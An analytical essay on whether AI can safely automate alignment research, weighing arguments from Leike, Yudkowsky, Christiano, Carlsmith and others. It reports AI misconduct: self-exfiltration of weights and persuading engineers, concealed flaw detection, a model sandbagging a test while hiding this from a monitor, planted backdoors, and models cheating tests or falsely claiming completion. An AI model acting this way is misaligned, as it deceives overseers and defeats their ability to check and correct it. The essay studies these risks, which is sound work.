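Filan raised the main worry with Leike, which is that an automated alignment researcher might be dangerous in itself because it would have to combine intelligence, creativity, planning towards a goal and great skill at thinking about misalignment. Leike proposed comparing two sets of skills. The first includes telling coherent lies, breaking through security to copy the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another computer, and persuading an engineer to do the copying. The second is whatever the system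 needs to help a lot with research. He thought people could measure both.

Leike published a post in September 2023 titled "Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability". Self-exfiltration is the technical name for a model copying its weights out of the laboratory. He told Filan that whether alignment research needs less ability than this is "an empirical question", and that it was very hard to know in which order larger models would gain these skills. This is more cautious than Elverlin's version of OpenAI's hope.

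Leike's team had already tried to measure one kind of concealment. The researchers put a flaw into a good answer and trained a model to tell the flawed version from the original. They also asked the model to criticise the answer and checked how often it mentioned the flaw. If the trained model spots 80% of the flaws but its criticisms mention only 50%, it can apparently detect some flaws that it does not report. Leike wrote in December 2022 that the difference was surprisingly small, but he worried that it did not shrink as models grew.

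Small differences in 2022 were weak evidence about later models. Leike told Wiblin that GPT-4 was not generally smart enough to put malicious code in a program where people could not find it, but that future models might be. A helpful system and one that only pretended to help would then look the same whenever people were watching. Developers would have some advantages, since they could look inside the model, erase its memory and check whether its answers were consistent.

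He also said that an automated researcher could presumably work on making AI more capable, but that a large training run took months, and people could use the system for alignment in the meantime. This is probably less reassuring now that developers get large improvements from further training of an existing model.

Leike also argued that if AI helped alignment and capabilities research equally, alignment would gain more because fewer people work on it. That depends on what "equally" means. Suppose a company has 50 alignment researchers and 500 people improving capabilities, and AI adds the work of 500 people to each group. Alignment research then has 11 times as much labour, and capabilities research only twice as much. But if AI makes every researcher three times as productive, both groups triple their output and the ratio between them stays the same. For alignment to gain more, the company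 would have to choose to give it a larger share of the AI labour than its share of the researchers, and OpenAI's record with the promised 20% of its computing power is not encouraging.

In December 2022 Leike answered the objection that only systems "too dangerous to run" could do alignment research. He wrote that a much weaker system could clearly help with OpenAI's kind of alignment research, and that if he was right, fairly ordinary AI systems would eventually demonstrate it. The 2026 experiments support his claim that AI can help, at least modestly, although their agents ran on some of the most capable models of the time. They don't yet show that fairly ordinary systems can do everything an alignment MVP must do.

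In a January 2026 post subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", Leike says he thinks a human-level automated alignment researcher is getting close. He expects it to come from a series of small improvements to existing models, so that developers can improve their safeguards along the way. His goal is a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. In 2022 he had also relied on the system being narrow, offline and limited in memory. The January argument doesn't use those limits and depends much more on the model being aligned. It could succeed even if alignment research were not easier than every dangerous task, because a laboratory might safely use a model capable of great harm if it had good enough reason to trust it.

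Leike would trust a human-level system partly because alignment researchers will be able to read and understand what it is doing, since alignment is their own field. That is reasonable for its code and papers, but less reassuring for the thinking behind them, because newer models such as Astra can do much more without writing out their reasoning.

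## Whether alignment research takes general intelligence or dangerous knowledge

Leike's case depends on a system being able to do alignment research without being good at nearly everything else. Elverlin doubted this in *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, because people had called much easier problems AGI-complete and because research is widely thought to require general reasoning. He left readers to infer that a system able to reason about anything could also work out how to do serious harm.

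Yudkowsky has made a different objection, which would apply even to a fairly narrow system. Alignment research is partly about deception, security and how to build AI, so a system that is good at it has learned things that would also help it do harm.

### What AGI-completeness would have to mean

When a reader asked for examples, Elverlin wrote that he had not seen a rigorous treatment of AGI-completeness like the one that exists for NP-completeness. He listed four problems that people had suggested: full self-driving, optical detection of objects, robust self-replicating machines, and robots that collaborate with humans.

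NP is a class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". One example is whether a party of 1,000 guests includes 50 people who all know each other. Checking a proposed group of 50 means checking only 1,225 pairs, but finding such a group could take an extremely long time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

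Computer scientists prove this with reductions, which turn one problem into another. Suppose a program can find groups of 50 people who are all strangers to each other. The same program can find 50 mutual acquaintances if every pair of acquaintances on the guest list is first relabeled as strangers, and every pair of strangers as acquaintances. The two problems are therefore equally hard, apart from a little extra work. Since the 1970s, researchers have connected thousands of problems in this way.

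Nobody has done anything similar for AGI-completeness. A reduction from alignment research to driving would have to turn any question about alignment into a driving problem whose solution answers the question. It is hard to imagine a driving problem that would explain why strong models sometimes ignore a weak teacher's mistakes. People who call driving AGI-complete usually mean, more loosely, that a machine would presumably need general intelligence to drive because human drivers use it in unusual situations, such as when a police officer waves them onto the wrong side of the road.

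Elverlin also describes alignment research as AGI-complete but much harder than other AGI-complete problems, which can't be right if all problems in the class are equally difficult. He could borrow a term from complexity theory, where an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP and may be harder. He could then say that driving is AGI-complete and alignment research is AGI-hard, so any system able to do the research would have general intelligence. But that argument still relies on the missing reductions.

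Something like a reduction exists in the other direction. A system good enough at AI research could train another system to drive, break into networks or design proteins. Yudkowsky describes a similar ability as dangerous in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. His example is a system smart enough to break into computers over the internet and build something smarter than itself on them. The reduction is a better argument than the one from AGI-completeness because it doesn't depend on intuitions about driving. It applies to an alignment MVP, which would have to understand how to train advanced models, but much less to a system that only runs the experiments people give it. Training a new model also takes data, time and a lot of computing power, which a developer can try to withhold.

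### Tasks that turned out not to need general intelligence

People have often been wrong about which tasks need general intelligence. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Optical object detection, which is on Elverlin's list, is now a common camera feature, and the software that does it can't hold a conversation.

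Yudkowsky gives another example, which he uses to support his view of what a superintelligence could do. Critics of his scenarios used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. He remarks that this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. But AlphaFold 2 does hardly anything else, so it also shows that a narrow system can solve a problem that seemed to require enormous intelligence.

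These examples make AGI-completeness a poor guide, but they don't show that alignment research is like chess. Chess and protein folding have clear right answers, and developers had plenty of games or known structures to train on. Alignment research as a whole has neither. Narrow programs failed for decades at other tasks that people called AI-complete, such as answering open-ended questions in ordinary language, and general language models eventually did them. The research agents of 2026 also ran on general models. Elverlin's second premise, that research needs general reasoning, therefore has better support than his first.

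Even so, a system can reason generally without being able to do any particular dangerous task. Human alignment researchers have general intelligence, but hardly any of them could break into a hardened browser or design a pathogen, though perhaps they could learn to in a few years. Unlike them, an AI doing alignment research would start with some knowledge of almost every field that people write about on the internet, and its developer could run thousands of copies at once, as OpenAI planned to do. Working together, those copies might manage an attack that no single human-level researcher could.

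### The book and the drive

Elverlin bet that AI would be able to drive a car from New York to San Francisco no later than three months after it could match the contribution of *Superintelligence*. Humans could help only with things like filling the tank.

He loses only if an AI makes a contribution of that kind and cars still can't make the drive a few months later. For example, if the contribution comes in January 2030, he wins if cars can make the drive by March and loses if they can't until June. If the drive becomes possible first, he wins however long the contribution takes, provided that cars don't lose the ability.

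Cars have come close to meeting Elverlin's condition for a long time. In 2015 a car built by Delphi, a parts supplier, went about 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York. Delphi said it drove itself 99% of the way, which would not have been enough to meet the condition. At the end of 2025 a Tesla owner, David Moss, reported that his car had driven about 2,700 miles from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, without him taking over, even to park. Tesla's executives congratulated him, but the claim rests mainly on his own account, and no independent body appears to have verified it. The route was also different, and a person sat in the driver's seat throughout.

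One successful trip doesn't show that cars can make the drive reliably. But if one trip is enough to make the drive "possible", then the drive came first and Elverlin has won, because no AI system is known to have contributed anything comparable to *Superintelligence*.

A win of this kind weakens his wider argument. If driving were AGI-complete, the software that drove Moss's car across the country should be able to do nearly any intellectual task, but it can't write a research proposal. So either driving does not require general intelligence, or only a harder version of it does, such as driving anywhere in any weather with nobody in the car, which cars have still not managed.

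The bet is also weak evidence about dangerous tasks, because driving across America isn't dangerous in the sense that matters to OpenAI's plan. A more relevant bet would replace the drive with a severe cyberattack. If OpenAI is right that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, Elverlin would have won that bet too, though his high standard for the research would have helped him.

### Whether AI abilities rise together

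The argument from general reasoning relies on a view about how intelligence works. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated thinking machines work, and that this is why general intelligence exists instead of unrelated special-purpose solutions. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* gives the example of the human brain, which can do astrophysics and category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics) although evolution never selected humans for either.

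Yudkowsky concludes that developers can't get the abilities they want without also getting related ones they don't want. He compares this to trying to build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, which is impossible because every method of driving red cars also works on blue cars.

This is clearly right about cars, since colour has nothing to do with driving. How far it applies to alignment research depends on which dangerous task we compare it with. An agent that can set up a training run to make a model more honest can probably set up one to make it better at hacking. Designing a pathogen has much less in common with alignment research.

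Christiano answered *AGI Ruin* two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists his agreements and then a larger number of disagreements, mostly without argument. He thought it very unclear whether AI systems would understand the world in a completely alien way or have roughly human strengths and weaknesses. They might understand the world less well than people do and make up for it by being faster and cheaper. He therefore expected AI to transform the world while it was still worse than people in many important ways.

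Christiano had originally added that such systems would also make human contributions to alignment obsolete, but he retracted this. He still thought the systems' contribution might be large compared with what people had done. A system with many weaknesses might be harmless and help a lot, but on Christiano's revised view, it probably wouldn't replace human alignment researchers.

Benchmark scores give some support to Yudkowsky's view. In November 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed how models' scores on many benchmarks vary together. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, so a single general factor accounted for most of the pattern. A second, more specific factor separated models that were good at working as agents but weaker at mathematics and images from those with the opposite strengths. Anthropic's Claude models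 stood out on this second factor.

A general factor in benchmark scores doesn't have to come from a single underlying ability. Among children of different ages, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Newer models have usually had more computing power and better data than older ones, and their developers try to improve many skills at once. That would make the scores rise together even if a developer could improve one skill without the others.

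A strong correlation also allows exceptions. Suppose that scores for alignment research and for hacking have a joint normal distribution across a large group of models, with a correlation of 0.9, and that a model needs an above-average score to do each task. Half the models can then do the research, and about one in seven of those can't hack (arccos(0.9)/π, or 14%). With a correlation of 0.99, the share falls to about one in 22. Adding more dangerous tasks can only reduce the number of models that can do the research but none of the dangerous tasks. These figures are only illustrative, but a laboratory needs just one such model, and it can try to build one on purpose.

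In the 2026 results, Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol much more in hacking than in biology, and Claude Opus 4.8 was far better at engineering than at research. So the general factor seems real over several years of progress, but a poor guide to what a particular model can do.

### Subjects a research system has to know

Yudkowsky's objection that alignment research requires knowledge of dangerous subjects doesn't depend on there being a general factor of intelligence. Carlsmith quotes a talk in which Yudkowsky said, "There's just so many dangerous domains you've got to operate in to do alignment." Yudkowsky said that an AI working on alignment would have to understand AI design, game theory, computer security and adversarial situations, and think in detail about how AI systems fail. If it was a language model, he said, it would also be very good at human psychology, because it would have been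 trained to predict what people write next.

He compared this with using AI to make people smarter. A system could search the genomes of accomplished people for genes linked to their success, work out which proteins those genes affect, and suggest a treatment for adults. It would have to understand biology but not its developers' weaknesses. Yudkowsky still thought that anyone who tried this would probably die, because a very smart system that understands biology is also dangerous. One can therefore accept that alignment research is the worse of the two plans without believing that any scientific research by AI would be safe.

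Carlsmith agrees that alignment research involves a wider and more dangerous range of subjects than most narrow science, and that this favours automating narrower work, other things being equal. But he thinks the alternatives have serious drawbacks. They generally require AI developers to hold back for a long time, and all except whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) produce helpers who lack many of AI's advantages. For example, developers can't copy a genetically enhanced scientist or read that scientist's thoughts directly.

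His other reply is that frontier models already have knowledge of these subjects, because developers train them on huge amounts of internet text, including arguments about how AI might deceive people. A company would have to change initial training drastically to build a system that had never been exposed to game theory or computer security. Carlsmith admits that alignment research would make a model engage with these subjects substantially more, but he thinks the extra risk is worth taking.

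This reply is strong against the idea of keeping an AI ignorant, but weaker against the worry that alignment work would make an AI more skilled, since skill comes mostly from practice. If a company trains a model on thousands of alignment tasks that involve spotting hidden flaws in code, the model will probably also get better at hiding flaws. Carlsmith's argument compares using a model for alignment with using the same model for other things. It doesn't settle how much more dangerous the model would become after being trained to excel at alignment.

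Whether alignment research takes dangerous knowledge also depends on the kind of research. Wen and colleagues' agents had to find better ways of learning from a weak teacher, which takes statistics and programming but little knowledge of human psychology. An agent that looks for deception in another model needs to know how a deceptive model would behave. One that tests a laboratory's safeguards by attacking them is practising a dangerous skill directly. A company could use its most trusted system for attacking safeguards and more ordinary ones for the rest.

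Yudkowsky and Soares have also suggested that the danger might come from the thinking that good research on any subject requires. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's doubt that anyone could train an AI "actress" to simulate him successfully without her becoming dangerous, because she would be past the point where a mind starts reflecting on itself. Soares has broadly endorsed a similar view, in which a system has to keep asking what it is trying to do and why in order to do some kinds of research well. The answers might change its aims, much as a philosophically minded person might decide on reflection that he cares about something different from what he had always believed. Nobody would then have a specific reason to expect the new aims to be good for people.

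This argument is about what a system would want, so it could be correct even if the system had no unusual ability to do harm. It is hard to test with the agents of 2026. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did little of the reflection that worries Soares, which may be one reason the agents' own research was poor.

### Research that also makes AI more capable

AI design overlaps with alignment research more than any other dangerous subject on Yudkowsky's list. OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a separate dangerous ability, so a system that was good enough at improving AI would count as dangerous even if it could not hack anything or design a pathogen.

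The same result can advance both alignment and capabilities. A method that helps a strong model learn coding from a weak teacher might one day help people supervise systems they can't fully check, and it would also help a company sell a better coding model. People who study what happens inside models may discover ways to make them more efficient. Some alignment work is more specialised. For example, a test of whether a model hides its abilities does little to make the next model smarter.

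Speeding up alignment research and other AI research equally doesn't change which finishes first. Suppose that at the present pace dangerous AI is four years away, and researchers need six years to learn how to align it. An assistant that doubles the speed of both cuts these times to two years and three years, so the solution still comes too late. For alignment research to catch up, the assistant would have to speed it up one and a half times as much as the rest of AI research.

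Carlsmith gives several replies to the worry about speeding up capabilities. Safety researchers can focus on using AI labour well once it exists, without making it arrive sooner. He thinks speeding up especially useful applications will often be worth it anyway, above all where they overlap little with general AI research. He also doubts that safety researchers should hold back much for this reason, because companies already spend so much on capabilities that the researchers' extra contribution is likely to be small.

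The last reply works best for a university or a small non-profit. OpenAI is one of the companies doing the spending, and it builds its research agents for the whole organisation. For OpenAI, the important question is how it divides the agents' time. If a new model doubles the speed of alignment research, somebody can always argue that a slightly more capable one would make it ten times faster, and the company then has a safety reason to build it.

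OpenAI has used Astra's generation of models to speed up its research while rating Astra below High in self-improvement. By OpenAI's own standard, then, a system can help with AI research before it becomes dangerous at it. The gap between the two will shrink as the help gets better, because OpenAI's goal is a fully autonomous AI researcher, which is nearly the same thing as a system that can improve AI.

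### Yudkowsky and Christiano on useful AI before dangerous AI

*AGI Ruin* appeared in June 2022, two months before OpenAI's plan. In it, Yudkowsky accepts that people can build harmless systems, and points out that a sponge is very safe. But he objects that a harmless system will not stop another company from building a dangerous one six months later, and uses Facebook's AI laboratory as his example.

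Yudkowsky thinks somebody with an early and powerful AI would have to carry out a "pivotal act", something large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His stock example is to burn all the GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI. He says he doesn't recommend this and offers it as a slight overestimate of the power required. He argues that an AI that could do it could build nanotechnology and operate all over the world, so it could also kill everyone. He concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts".

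This argument doesn't show that alignment research takes dangerous ability. If a harmless system could work out how to align a powerful one, its developers might then build the powerful one safely and use it. Yudkowsky has to add that no harmless system could work this out, or that people couldn't tell whether it had succeeded.

Christiano rejects the need for a pivotal act. He thinks aligned systems could reduce the danger gradually, without any single decisive step, by advancing alignment research, showing convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and using up the opportunities an unaligned system might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. He also thinks governments would see a laboratory with overwhelming power as a threat to their existence, and that Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond.

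Their most direct disagreement about a gap is over timing. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong about how useful AI would become, including for alignment, before it was catastrophically dangerous. He expected AI systems to begin generating ideas, spotting problems with them and proposing changes, at first in a small way, well before they could double the pace of AI research. By the time they could, he thought, they would also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He expected AI to do research and development much as people do and to get better at it gradually, rather than suddenly crossing a threshold at which it could improve AI.

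Experience since 2022 fits the first part of this forecast, because AI gave modest help with alignment research before there was any published sign that it could take control from humanity. It is still unclear whether AI can speed up the whole of alignment research as much as Christiano expected.

Christiano also disputes Yudkowsky's picture of a system that quietly waits until it can build nanotechnology and kill everyone at once. He argues that developers constantly train their models to do impressive things, which selects against any model that holds back, so people should see systems do slightly less impressive things first. Before an AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems would either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research. The first possibility would not help OpenAI's plan. The selection argument also covers only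 what developers train for. When OpenAI told it to, Astra could do badly on a test on purpose and usually hide this from a monitor.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about manipulation. As Christiano reads him, Yudkowsky expects any AI capable of a pivotal act to also be very good at manipulating people, so having AI systems debate in front of human judges would be pointless. Christiano replies that an AI with a human-like balance of abilities would become superhuman at research and persuasion at around the same time, and that either could come first. He says developers can favour research by training mainly on it, designing tools for it and having many AI systems work on it together. He also suggests, very tentatively, that AI may have a natural advantage in research, because humans evolved to influence one another but not to do science.

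Christiano is still not optimistic about the time available. He agrees with Yudkowsky that there probably won't be strong technical obstacles right around human level, and he thinks AI could go from doing a tiny part of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. He also grants that helpful AI does not remove the problem, since if people can't solve alignment, it is fair to ask why AI systems would.

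Yudkowsky and Soares built on that last doubt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Resources for Chapter 11*, on the book's companion website, lists "Can't we just direct AI to solve the problem for us?" among the questions that the chapter answers. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI capable of strong superalignment, their term for AI itself solving the alignment problem, would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy", according to a passage quoted in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book.

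This denies a gap more directly than anything in *AGI Ruin* does. It assumes that human-level research would not be enough, even if a great deal of it were done quickly, and that the problem needs a system smarter than people. Carlsmith takes that possibility seriously but doesn't assume it. An alignment MVP might also make progress in steps, by helping to align a slightly more capable system that then helps with the next one. To rule this out, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that one of these steps would fail before the problem is solved.

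The reply to the book also questions the book's authors' confidence about trust. The reply's author doesn't think it is obvious how hard it will be to get AI systems to follow instructions reliably, while a commenter thinks it is obviously extremely difficult. Lawfare's December 2025 review calls the book's central thesis unproven and names three questions it leaves open, including what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI, the period when a useful but fairly safe research system would have to exist.

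That period might be very short. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that progress could be gradual until developers find a way to generate much better training data, for example by having models learn from their own attempts. In the commenter's view, existing models are already so capable that this might take them straight to AGI. A laboratory would then struggle to stop at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people. Christiano expects more gradual progress, with training continuing as intelligence increases, which would give developers more chances to stop.

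## Whether work that is hard to check is learned later

Christiano suggested that developers could make AI systems better at research than at manipulating people by training them mainly on research. To do that with reinforcement learning, they have to score the research. A system can get far more practice at a skill that is quick to score than at one that is slow to score. If the scores are often wrong, more practice may not help.

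Hacking is easy to score. A developer can hide a secret string of characters on a test server and ask a model to find it. A simple program can check the model's answer in a fraction of a second, and a correct answer almost certainly means the model broke in. Capabilities research is often easy to score too, since a program can measure whether a new training method made a model better at mathematics. But no program can measure whether a model is aligned. Models might therefore be able to automate hacking and capabilities research before they can do good alignment research, even if alignment research takes no more intelligence.

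Work that is hard to check can take far more time to rate. If each of InstructGPT's 300,000 training episodes had produced a research paper that took 12 hours to review, rating them all would have taken 3.6 million hours, or about 1,800 people working full time for a year. The developers would also have had to trust the reviewers' verdicts.

This argument is strongest for hacking and for AI that improves AI. It is weaker for engineering viruses, because finding out whether an altered virus spreads more easily takes laboratory work, and for taking over the world, which no model can practise and get a score for. That fits Astra's results, which improved much more in hacking than in biology. But hacking alone would be enough to refute the claim that Elverlin doubted.

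Developers might also get good alignment research without scoring it, by training a model on work that machines can score until it has general abilities that carry over to other work. Carlsmith thinks this may be how hard-to-check work gets automated, but he warns that it might take a much more powerful system, with a greater risk of scheming. The first system able to do good alignment research might then already be able to do several dangerous tasks.

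### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In 2024 Leike described research tasks as lying on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them, as they often do about what a paper's results imply.

A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. It is hard to write down exactly what makes something a bus, but people can tell whether a photograph contains one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, which they call "hard-to-supervise". A developer can reduce random mistakes by averaging the ratings of more reviewers, but this doesn't remove a bias they all share. If all the reviewers are too easily impressed by long reports, training on their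 ratings will produce long reports, however many reviewers there are.

Even work that seems easy to check involves decisions that are hard to check. An agent that tests a model by trying to provoke bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* argued that such decisions occur throughout the research process, so people can't separate them out and check only them.

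Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research has more tasks that are hard to check than capabilities research does. In capabilities research, people can train a model, run a benchmark, change the training and try again. The equivalent in alignment would be to put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see whether it did any. Since nobody can safely do that, researchers use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how far this evidence applies to the powerful model.

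Benchmarks can mislead capabilities researchers too, but the mistakes usually do less harm. Carlsmith points out that a company can start again if a model's cheating or flattery leads to a bad training run, but it might not get another chance if the same behaviour leaves a critical flaw in the argument that a model is safe.

### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith's three kinds of research all occur in both capabilities and alignment work.

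| Kind of research | Capabilities example | Alignment example |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | Reduce a model's errors in predicting internet text | Reduce how often a model flatters its users |
| Normal science | Find out why a training method stops working on larger models | Find out whether penalising bad intentions in a model's written reasoning stops it cheating or only hides the intentions |
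| Conceptual research | Make an overall plan for building AGI | Work out how an AI might deceive its developers before any AI can do it |

Carlsmith classifies research by how people can check it, not by the kind of thinking it takes. He calls research conceptual if people have to decide whether to rely on it before they can test it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't meet Carlsmith's definition because people could test it with mathematics and observations. Some proposals for supervising advanced AI were conceptual in this sense at first and became testable once models improved.

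Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating normal science in alignment. Scientists have a good record of reaching agreement in fields with plenty of experiments, and alignment researchers can experiment on a model's behaviour and internal workings at computer speed, whereas biologists often have to wait for cells to grow. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power than capabilities experiments. There is no obvious reason for this part of alignment research to be automated much later than capabilities research.

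He is more worried about conceptual research, because people have a much weaker record of settling disputes about philosophy, politics and the future. But he is not sure conceptual research will be harder to automate. In April 2025 he already thought frontier models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and a philosopher doesn't have to wait for experiments.

The argument that hard-to-score work is learned later therefore applies mainly to the last two jobs in alignment research, producing new concepts and judging whether a successor is safe. A plan can largely avoid this problem if it needs AI only for experiments and metrics, but not if it needs an alignment MVP.

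### Whether checking is easier than producing

OpenAI's plan relied on the premise that people can evaluate alignment research much more easily than they can produce it. If so, they could also use these evaluations to train better systems.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike defended the premise that checking work is easier than doing it. His examples include NP problems, such as finding 50 mutual acquaintances at a large party. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one. Companies have to judge employees' work in much less time than the work takes. Leike argues that if this were impossible, promotions and firings would be essentially random.

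His example closest to alignment research is peer review at NeurIPS. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet two committees that judged the same papers agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them.

Much of the 77% agreement could arise by chance, because most papers get rejected. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers. Two committees that chose at random would both accept a paper 6.25% of the time and both reject it 56.25% of the time, so they would agree on 62.5% of papers. With 77% agreement, 11.5% of all papers are accepted by the first committee and rejected by the second. That is nearly half of the papers the first committee accepts, which fits the estimate that about half of accepted papers would fail a second review. Reviewers do detect something about quality, but not reliably enough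 for a developer to safely deploy a powerful model based on their verdict. Agreement between reviewers also doesn't show that they are right.

Leike named some exceptions himself. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether somebody else has forged it. Buyers can't easily tell whether a dietary supplement works or contains what the label claims, and he noted that such markets often fill with poor products. He also warned that work designed to deceive may be much harder to check than honest work. For example, a malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who didn't know this trick would miss it.

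Leike also argued, and repeated in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would be in trouble as well. Somebody who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else that it worked, so every developer would have to find one independently. He thought this would be strange, and took that as a reason for hope.

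Carlsmith gives a reason why people might be able to check human research but not AI research. Researchers reading a colleague's paper usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right. They have less evidence of that for an AI system, so they have to rely more on the paper itself. He compares this with a manager who can find an employee's honest programming mistakes but would miss a bug the employee had deliberately hidden.

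The most direct evidence against Leike's premise is that alignment experts have disagreed for years about which research is any good. Leike admitted in the same post that the field "largely disagrees about whether any conceptual piece constitutes real progress", which was part of his reason for preferring work with a measurable result. Yudkowsky's 2025 book shows that his dispute with Christiano, for example, is far from over. Carlsmith asks whose opinion would decide whether an AI's research had reached the level of top human experts. He adds that philosophers often agree that an argument is good even when they disagree about its conclusion, so reviewers might still recognise high-quality work. But a developer deciding whether to deploy a model needs the right conclusion as well as a good argument.

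Even if evaluating work is easier than producing it, as Leike assumes, evaluation may still not be reliable enough. Reviewing a bridge design is easier than creating one, but a reviewer can still miss the flaw that makes the bridge collapse.

### How a safety assessment could mislead its authors

The May 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues is about AI agents with no hidden objective that produce convincing research with serious mistakes in it, so its argument doesn't assume that any AI system is trying to deceive people. They accept that agents might also sabotage the research, or might fail to find a solution, in which case the developers would know that the agents had failed.

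An "overall safety assessment" is an estimate of the probability that the next generation of agents is not scheming. To justify deployment, the assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred systems assessed at a 1% risk turns out to be scheming. If the new agents will do alignment research, the assessment must also include an estimate of whether people will be able to judge that research well enough.

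The assessment involves several tasks that are hard to supervise: deciding what indirect evidence shows about a more capable system, combining many uncertain findings, and choosing which lines of research to pursue. Bowkis and colleagues expect both people and AI systems to make mistakes in this work.

In other sciences, researchers have had time to correct such mistakes. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea, and the long delay did little harm. But a mistaken assessment that a model is safe could lead a company to deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

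Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes could be harder to find in AI research than in human research.

- Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. This removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones that they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, so reviewers may not look for them. An agent might give a test for scheming the file name "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal its purpose to the model taking it.
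- Agents that share the same weights, data and training are likely to make the same mistakes.
- Agents can produce a huge amount of research. Reviewers may have to hurry, and they will find it harder to see how the findings depend on one another.
- A method for aligning superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

Not all of these reasons apply to the near future. Human approval matters less when a machine can check the result, and a human-level researcher would probably produce few arguments that no expert could follow. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that research done by AI could contain more hidden mistakes than comparable human research, even after people have reviewed it. They don't measure how many mistakes either kind contains.

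They have evidence that current models misreport their work. They cite the companies' system cards, which report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. These are extreme cases, because an honest agent could only report failure. The two figures also measure different behaviour, and neither shows how often the models cheat on ordinary research. But an agent working on an unsolved problem may well face a task that it can't do. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar behaviour in everyday use, where AI systems oversell their work and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger or harder tasks.

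#### Ten papers with one assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when each paper behind it is sound on its own. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that agents write ten papers, each with evidence that the next generation is not scheming. All ten rely on the "persona selection model", a theory of why AI agents behave as they do. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

They don't quantify this effect, but it can be large. As an invented example, suppose that before reading the papers, the developers think there is a 20% chance that the new system is scheming. Suppose also that each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, ten of them multiply the odds that the system is not scheming by 2^10, or 1,024. Those odds rise from 4:1 to 4,096:1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%.

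Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that the developers learn nothing from the papers if it is. The chance of scheming is then 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.02%, or about 2%, which is more than 80 times the earlier figure. Ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce the chance of scheming, but one good test of the theory might.

Developers can allow for a shared assumption if they know about it. They can easily see when two papers use the same method for looking inside a model, but other connections may be invisible and can appear suddenly. For example, if a new system learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once. The developers could ask an agent to choose a few key papers to rely on, but they would then have to trust its choice.

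### Being unable to do the work and being unable to judge it

Two agents might each write a report concluding that a new model is safe, one because it has analysed the evidence correctly and the other because it has learned to write reports that reviewers like. If the developers can't tell the reports apart, they can't safely act on either, even though one of the agents can do the job.

Elverlin's claim is about what systems can do, so the correct agent belongs in S(R) even if nobody recognises its ability. The argument that easily scored work is learned sooner suggests that such an agent will arrive late, because developers can't train the ability directly. Bowkis and colleagues' argument mostly concerns what happens if people can't recognise good work. It shows that developers might not benefit much from a gap, but not that there is no gap.

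Making the system more capable helps if it can't do the research, but may worsen the problem if people can't judge the research, because a more capable system can produce more complicated work. Failure is also easier to notice when the system can't do the research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested wrote papers that experts could see were bad, so nobody was likely to rely on those papers.

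Criminals have much less trouble judging an AI's work than alignment researchers do. A hacker can run an exploit to see whether it works, without understanding it or trusting the system that wrote it. Even if AI became equally good at hacking and alignment research at the same time, people might be able to use it for hacking first.

### Starting with the work that people can check

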